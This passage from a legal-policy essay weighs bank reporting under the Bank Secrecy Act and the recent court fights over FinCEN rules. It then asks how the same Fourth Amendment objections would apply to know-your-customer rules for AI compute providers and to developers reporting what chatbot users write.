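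FinCEN's own evidence that bank reporting is useful is a survey of about 1,400 users, 91 percent of whom found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN admits that low response rates may limit the survey's value, and investigators have little reason to rate the data poorly when they get it for free.

The cost is uncertain too. The $59 billion figure comes from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks. The study covered financial-crime compliance in general, so the figure probably includes work that banks would do without these reports. It also leaves out the cost to customers who lose their accounts.

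Better figures should exist by now, because a law that took effect in January 2021 required the government to report how often these filings lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. Anthony and his Cato colleague Norbert Michel wrote to FinCEN about the missing statistics in February 2022, and in May 2026 Anthony testified that they were still overdue. The government has had ample time to show that the system works, so its failure to publish these figures counts against the system.

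Based on the available figures, Anthony's criticism is much more convincing for cash reports than for suspicious activity reports. Banks and other firms file more than 20 million cash reports a year, but only about 30 IRS investigations in 2025 began with one. About 290 began with a suspicious activity report, although firms file fewer than a quarter as many of those.

### The $10,000 limit in today's money

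The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never raised it for inflation. GAO calculated that the inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023. If prices have risen about 3 percent a year since then, the equivalent in 2026 is roughly $80,000. Anthony starts from the Treasury's 1945 rules instead and gets about $180,000. The teacher's $12,000 is worth about what $1,500 was in 1972, too little to require a report.

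This also strengthens the legal objection. The cash reports that the Court upheld in *Shultz* covered only unusually large transactions, but inflation has since extended them to transactions worth much less in real terms, without a vote in Congress.

Raising the dollar threshold for cash reports to match inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014, according to GAO. The IRS defends the current threshold by noting that in nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000. But this does not show that those investigations would have failed without the reports. Nearly 80 percent of the IRS's main subjects also had a suspicious activity report, which a higher threshold for cash reports would not eliminate.

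### The $200 border order

In March 2025, by contrast, FinCEN ordered shops that cash checks, exchange currency and wire money in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The law allows FinCEN to issue temporary orders like this without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Andrew Wimer (2025) of the Institute for Justice pointed out that many of the customers have no bank account and use these shops to cash paychecks or send money to family.

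Esperanza Gomez Escobar, who owns a small shop in San Diego, sued with the institute's help. She argued that the order violated the Fourth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), her shop expected to spend about 15 to 17 extra hours a day on reports. In the one week the order applied to it, the shop lost more than half the customers to whom she explained the requirement. A competitor five minutes away was outside the area the order covered and did not have to report.

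The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in her favor by two votes to one in July 2026. The majority held that FinCEN had probably made a general rule but called it an order, and should have consulted the public first. It also held that FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost to businesses. The judges expressly declined to decide the Fourth Amendment claim, as the civil-liberties site Papers, Please! (2026) reported. They also did not consider the rights of the customers named in the reports.

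A trial court in Texas went further, finding that the order "likely violates the Fourth Amendment". One business in that case had estimated that its reports would rise from nine a week to 50,000. On December 7, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, also upheld a block on the order. Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026) describes a ruling based on agency procedure. The government had relied on an internal memo that listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such businesses, neither on the border.

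These rulings have not ended the policy. FinCEN reissued the order in September 2025 with a reporting threshold of $1,000 and a larger area, exempting businesses protected by the injunctions. It renewed the order for parts of New Mexico and Texas a year later. FinCEN director Andrea Gacki could not tell Congress in September 2025 how many criminals the reports had helped catch, according to Anthony.

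### The real-estate rule

The lawsuit over house sales was also about the limits of FinCEN's authority. A rule adopted in 2024 required title companies and other professionals to report almost all transfers of homes to companies or trusts when the buyer did not use a mortgage. The rule took effect on March 1, 2026. On March 19, a federal judge in Texas, Jeremy Kernodle, struck it down in Flowers Title's case, ruling that the Bank Secrecy Act did not authorize it.

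Courts disagree on this point. A Florida judge reached the opposite conclusion a month before Kernodle's decision, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*. The government appealed that decision in May, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2026), and the appeal appears to be pending. FinCEN is not requiring the reports in the meantime.

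Both sets of lawsuits show that businesses can stop a reporting rule without overturning *Miller*. But these victories may not last, because FinCEN can consult the public and reissue the rule, and Congress can give it the power it lacks.

### What Congress could change

The mildest remedy is to raise the reporting limits. Representative Barry Loudermilk reintroduced a bill to do so in March 2025, and Senators John Kennedy and Tim Scott introduced another that October. Neither had changed the $10,000 limit by early December 2026, and either will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Higher limits would cost investigators most cash reports but few of the leads that start their cases. The teacher's $12,000 would no longer require a cash report, but it might still lead to a suspicious activity report. The $5,000 limit for those reports dates from 1996, and prices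 have only about doubled since, so her $12,000 would exceed the limit even if it were adjusted for inflation.

Congress could instead remove the exceptions in the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which Anthony also wants to strengthen. Without the exception for compulsory reports, a federal agent would usually need a subpoena, and would have to notify the teacher, before seeing the bank's information about her. Notice would let her object, but it would also warn a money launderer. Investigators could no longer search everyone's reports for leads. The Act would still not cover state and local police.

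Anthony suggested a more ambitious option to Congress, which is to abolish the reports and make investigators get a warrant for the records they need. Congress would have to do both, because under *Miller* investigators could otherwise still get the records with a subpoena. Without the reports, investigators would lose the leads that now come from suspicious activity reports. The IRS says that teams around the country that review these and other reports seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years.

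Anthony's most far-reaching proposal is to repeal the whole system, including know-your-customer rules, and let banks decide what to ask their customers and when to alert the police. Of the four remedies, this one would most help people whose accounts banks close because monitoring those accounts is expensive. It would also hinder investigators the most, because even with a warrant they might find that the bank had never checked who the customer was.

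## Do the same objections apply to monitoring computing power and AI customers?

Proposals to monitor artificial intelligence have already drawn on bank reporting. Training an advanced AI model takes enormous computing power, which many developers rent from compute providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies know who rents their chips and for how long, much as a bank knows who holds an account. Some researchers and officials want the providers to verify their customers and report some of those customers to the government. Similar questions arise about monitoring model customers, the people and firms that use a finished model, although what they type into it is usually far more private than a cash deposit.

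### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Egan and Heim (2023) borrowed openly from the Bank Secrecy Act in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They worried that Chinese companies unable to buy advanced American chips could still rent them remotely, and they wanted the government to have early warning of dangerous models. Under their scheme, a provider would verify any customer whose total use of computing power was about to cross a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered very few customers.

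The provider would have checked those customers thoroughly. It might collect the home addresses and identification numbers of a company's owners and key staff, ask what the computing power was for, and watch for usage that did not fit the answer. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs included unclear funding, an unusually large order, and directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. Such a report would resemble a suspicious activity report more than a currency transaction report.

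Egan and Heim emphasized that the provider would not need to see the customer's code or data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing. In this respect their scheme is less intrusive than bank reporting, since a payment record can show that a customer paid a psychiatrist. They also expected customers to divide large training runs into smaller projects, much as some bank customers split deposits to avoid reports. Providers could catch this by sharing information about their customers, but then more companies would hold that information.

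### The Commerce Department's draft rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined requirements from two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on foreigners who used those companies to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have described the training run and given the customer's name, physical and email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment.

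The rule was aimed at foreigners, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, providers would have had to identify the beneficial owner of American accounts too, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the account. The identity checks would also have applied to customers who were not doing large training runs. The trade group i2Coalition filed 39 pages of objections, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), on behalf of its members, which are mostly small or medium-sized businesses rather than the few very large companies that Egan and Heim had in mind.

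The draft rule has not taken effect. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. As of early December 2026, the department appears to have neither completed nor formally withdrawn it.

The nearest successor is an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule should stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide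 significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule does not revive the 2024 draft's reports on training runs, but data-center operators will have to find out who owns their larger customers. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

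### When does a compute provider become a government agent?

In *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Lisa Lu, then a law student at Stanford, examined how the Constitution would limit such rules. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so Lu first asked whether a provider that monitors its customers is a government agent. The Supreme Court has set no clear test. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company cooperated with officials, or whether it was performing a public function.

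Most of the recent cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report these images when they find them, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have therefore treated the companies' scanning as a private search. One court accepted little more than Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose.

Lu concluded that the Commerce draft would not have turned providers into government agents, because they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about. This is a little too confident. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) noted that "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from willful blindness. A provider that might be punished for failing to notice a training run has a reason to look for it. The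 case for treating providers as government agents would be clearer if a law ordered them to inspect training data, since there is no public sign that they do this for their own purposes.

Under *Miller*, a provider's customers must show that they have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what it reports, even if they show that it acts as a government agent.

### Usage figures and encrypted data

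Lu thinks these objections would probably fail for usage figures. Records of how much computing power a customer bought, and when, resemble the list of dialed numbers in *Smith*, which the phone company also recorded for its own business. Appeals courts have treated internet addresses and the address lines of emails the same way.

Lu thinks customers have a much better claim to the data they store and process. They can encrypt it with keys that only they hold, and they can use "confidential computing", which processes data inside isolated hardware that the provider cannot see into. Lu compares encrypted data to papers in a locked briefcase. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not by itself create a right to privacy. Lu answers that people can learn a language but cannot realistically guess an encryption key.

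*Chatrie*, decided the year after Lu wrote, strengthens this step the most and makes encryption less important. The Supreme Court mentioned emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers, and it did not say the user had to encrypt them. Since *Chatrie* also protects small amounts of data, inspectors could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by asking only for a sample of a company's training data.

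There are two reasons for caution. *Chatrie* was about location data, so the Court did not have to decide the point about documents. Kagan also tied her reasoning to the ordinary use of phones, which is very different from renting thousands of chips. Still, a company's training data seems to belong to the company at least as much as a calendar on Google's servers belongs to the person who keeps it.

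### Terms of service and free speech

A provider might argue that its customers agreed to be monitored, but courts disagree about this. A federal trial court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his files by accepting its terms of service. But the Sixth Circuit held that customers could still expect their emails to be private even though the provider's terms allowed it to look at them. Lu found that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and do not mention monitoring for the police, so accepting them may well not amount to consent.

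*Chatrie* also helps customers here, because the Court gave little weight to the fact that users had turned on a service that did not properly explain what it would record. Providers could respond by writing clearer terms, but if the government required every provider to include them, it would be hard to say that customers had freely agreed.

Lu's remaining objection is one that providers could raise under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this is not too burdensome. A customer's name and chip-hours would qualify. Whether the customer's model could help hackers is a matter of judgment, and Lu thinks courts would examine a duty to report such judgments more strictly. But banks have had to report their suspicions for decades, and courts may be reluctant to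 accept an argument that would also put those reports in doubt.

Lu also argues that the government would be compelling speech if it ordered a provider to write decryption software. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never decided the point. The compelled-speech argument is the least certain part of Lu's case. The main precedents were about people who wanted to publish encryption code, which is more obviously speech than a tool built for investigators, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew the most famous of them. *Chatrie* doesn't affect either free-speech argument.

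### One company's records

A small American company might rent chips to train a medical model on hospital notes. If a new law ordered its provider to report the company's name and payments, its usage log and its training data, the provider would arguably be a government agent when reporting all three, because the law would compel it to act.

The company deliberately gave the provider its name and payment details, which reveal only who it is and what it spent. Under *Miller*, reporting those details is almost certainly not a search.

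The usage log is a slightly closer case, though the company would probably still lose. It could not rent the chips without creating a log, which helps its claim after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But the log shows only that, say, 1,000 chips ran for three weeks. That may be a valuable business secret, but it reveals little about anyone's private life, and the Supreme Court said in 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

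The hospital notes are different because they describe patients' illnesses, and the company stored them with the provider without sharing them in the ordinary sense. If the provider opened them on government orders, that would very likely be a search. The same goes for confidential prompts that the company's staff typed into a model running on the rented chips.

A company based abroad would have a weaker claim. The Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It is less clear whether the amendment protects foreigners' data on American servers, but a rule limited to foreign customers is easier to defend in court than one that covers Americans.

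### Inspecting the provider's files

Compute providers have their own Fourth Amendment rights, which matter if officials want to look through their files. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. It held that officials may inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if they have a substantial reason, requiring warrants would defeat the purpose, and the law limits the inspectors' discretion.

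The Court refused to extend this exception to hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show its guest register to the police. The Court struck down the rule 5–4 because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court noted that it had treated only liquor, guns, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries.

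Cloud computing has no comparable history of regulation, so courts would probably strike down a law that let officials inspect a provider's customer files on the spot. That wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because officials could instead use a subpoena, which the provider could challenge before complying. The hotels in *Patel* didn't dispute that the city could make them keep the registers. *Patel* also doesn't clearly prevent the government from requiring routine reports, which the Court upheld over the banks' objections in *Shultz*. The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, not their guests.

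### Monitoring without looking at the data

The legally safest design never touches customers' data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that providers can use billing records and basic technical data, which they mostly have already, to calculate how much computing power a customer used and probably tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Providers cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer tested it for dangers, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

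This design avoids most of the Fourth Amendment problem, but it also limits what the government learns. Lu points out that the easiest figures to collect may not be the best indicators of danger. Officials who find them uninformative may then ask for more information.

The scheme could also expand in other ways. Heim and colleagues suggest including American customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A fixed threshold would cover more customers each year as training runs grow, just as inflation has made the $10,000 reporting rule apply to deposits of less and less real value. Egan and Heim recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, which could raise it, or lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

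### Are prompts more like emails or search queries?

Chatbots have hundreds of millions of customers, most of them individuals. The schoolteacher might ask one whether she is depressed, how to leave her husband, or what to do with $12,000 in cash. No court seems to have settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects such prompts. The answer may depend on whether judges compare them to emails and documents or to search queries.

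Pennsylvania's Supreme Court gave search queries little protection in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). Police investigating a rape had obtained a warrant for Google to identify anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address shortly before the attack, which led them to John Kurtz. The lead opinion reasoned that ordinary users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their searches, because Google tells them it collects this information and they could use more private tools. Six months later, *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about Location History, so *Kurtz* is now a weaker guide, although *Chatrie* did not concern search queries.

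A prompt is more like an email or a document than a search query. Users send both prompts and search queries to a company's computers to get an answer, but chatbots usually save conversations for the user to reread and continue, as an email service does, and people often explain their problems to chatbots at length. In his *Chatrie* opinion, Gorsuch asked whether the Supreme Court meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. If it did, the teacher's prompts are protected when she types them on her phone, and it would be strange if they lost that protection on her laptop.

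In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), however, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He relied partly on the company's privacy policy, which allowed it to disclose data to the authorities. But privilege covers much less than the Fourth Amendment does. For example, the police generally need a warrant to open a letter to a friend in the mail, even though the letter is not privileged.

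Investigators have used warrants for chat logs in at least some cases. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the government asked OpenAI who had typed them and what else that person had written. As in *Kurtz*, investigators started with the words and used a warrant to look for the person who had typed them.

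### When AI developers report their users

AI developers already check some customers, though no law requires it. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are in China or other places where it does not offer its services. Collecting names this way would raise few Fourth Amendment problems even if the government required it, because banks have long done the same.

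Reporting what customers write is more serious. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not then reporting people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. OpenAI had banned the account of the attacker in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the shooting, but had not told the police. Canadian ministers demanded changes after the shooting, and the company loosened its criteria for reporting users.

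If a developer reads a conversation for its own reasons and chooses to report it, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and the police may read what its staff read. Courts disagree about whether investigators may open material that only software has flagged. In the child-abuse cases, as Lu explains, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that investigators went beyond the company's private search when they opened material that no employee had viewed, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed it. Developers will often have to rely on software because they have so many conversations to check, so this disagreement could matter a great deal for chatbots.

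Congress could probably require developers to report threats they happen to find, as it does with images of child abuse. A law that made them scan every conversation for signs of crime would be much harder to defend. The developers would very likely count as government agents, and after *Chatrie* their customers would have a strong claim to privacy in the conversations. In effect, the government would be searching the private writings of everyone who uses a chatbot, though it suspects almost none of them of a crime.

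Such a law would also repeat the worst features of suspicious activity reports on a larger scale. Developers penalized for missing a threat would tend to report too much, as banks do. Novelists, worried parents and people with dark thoughts write things that software could wrongly flag as plans to do harm. By comparison, a report that a company has rented 10,000 chips affects few people and discloses little about them.
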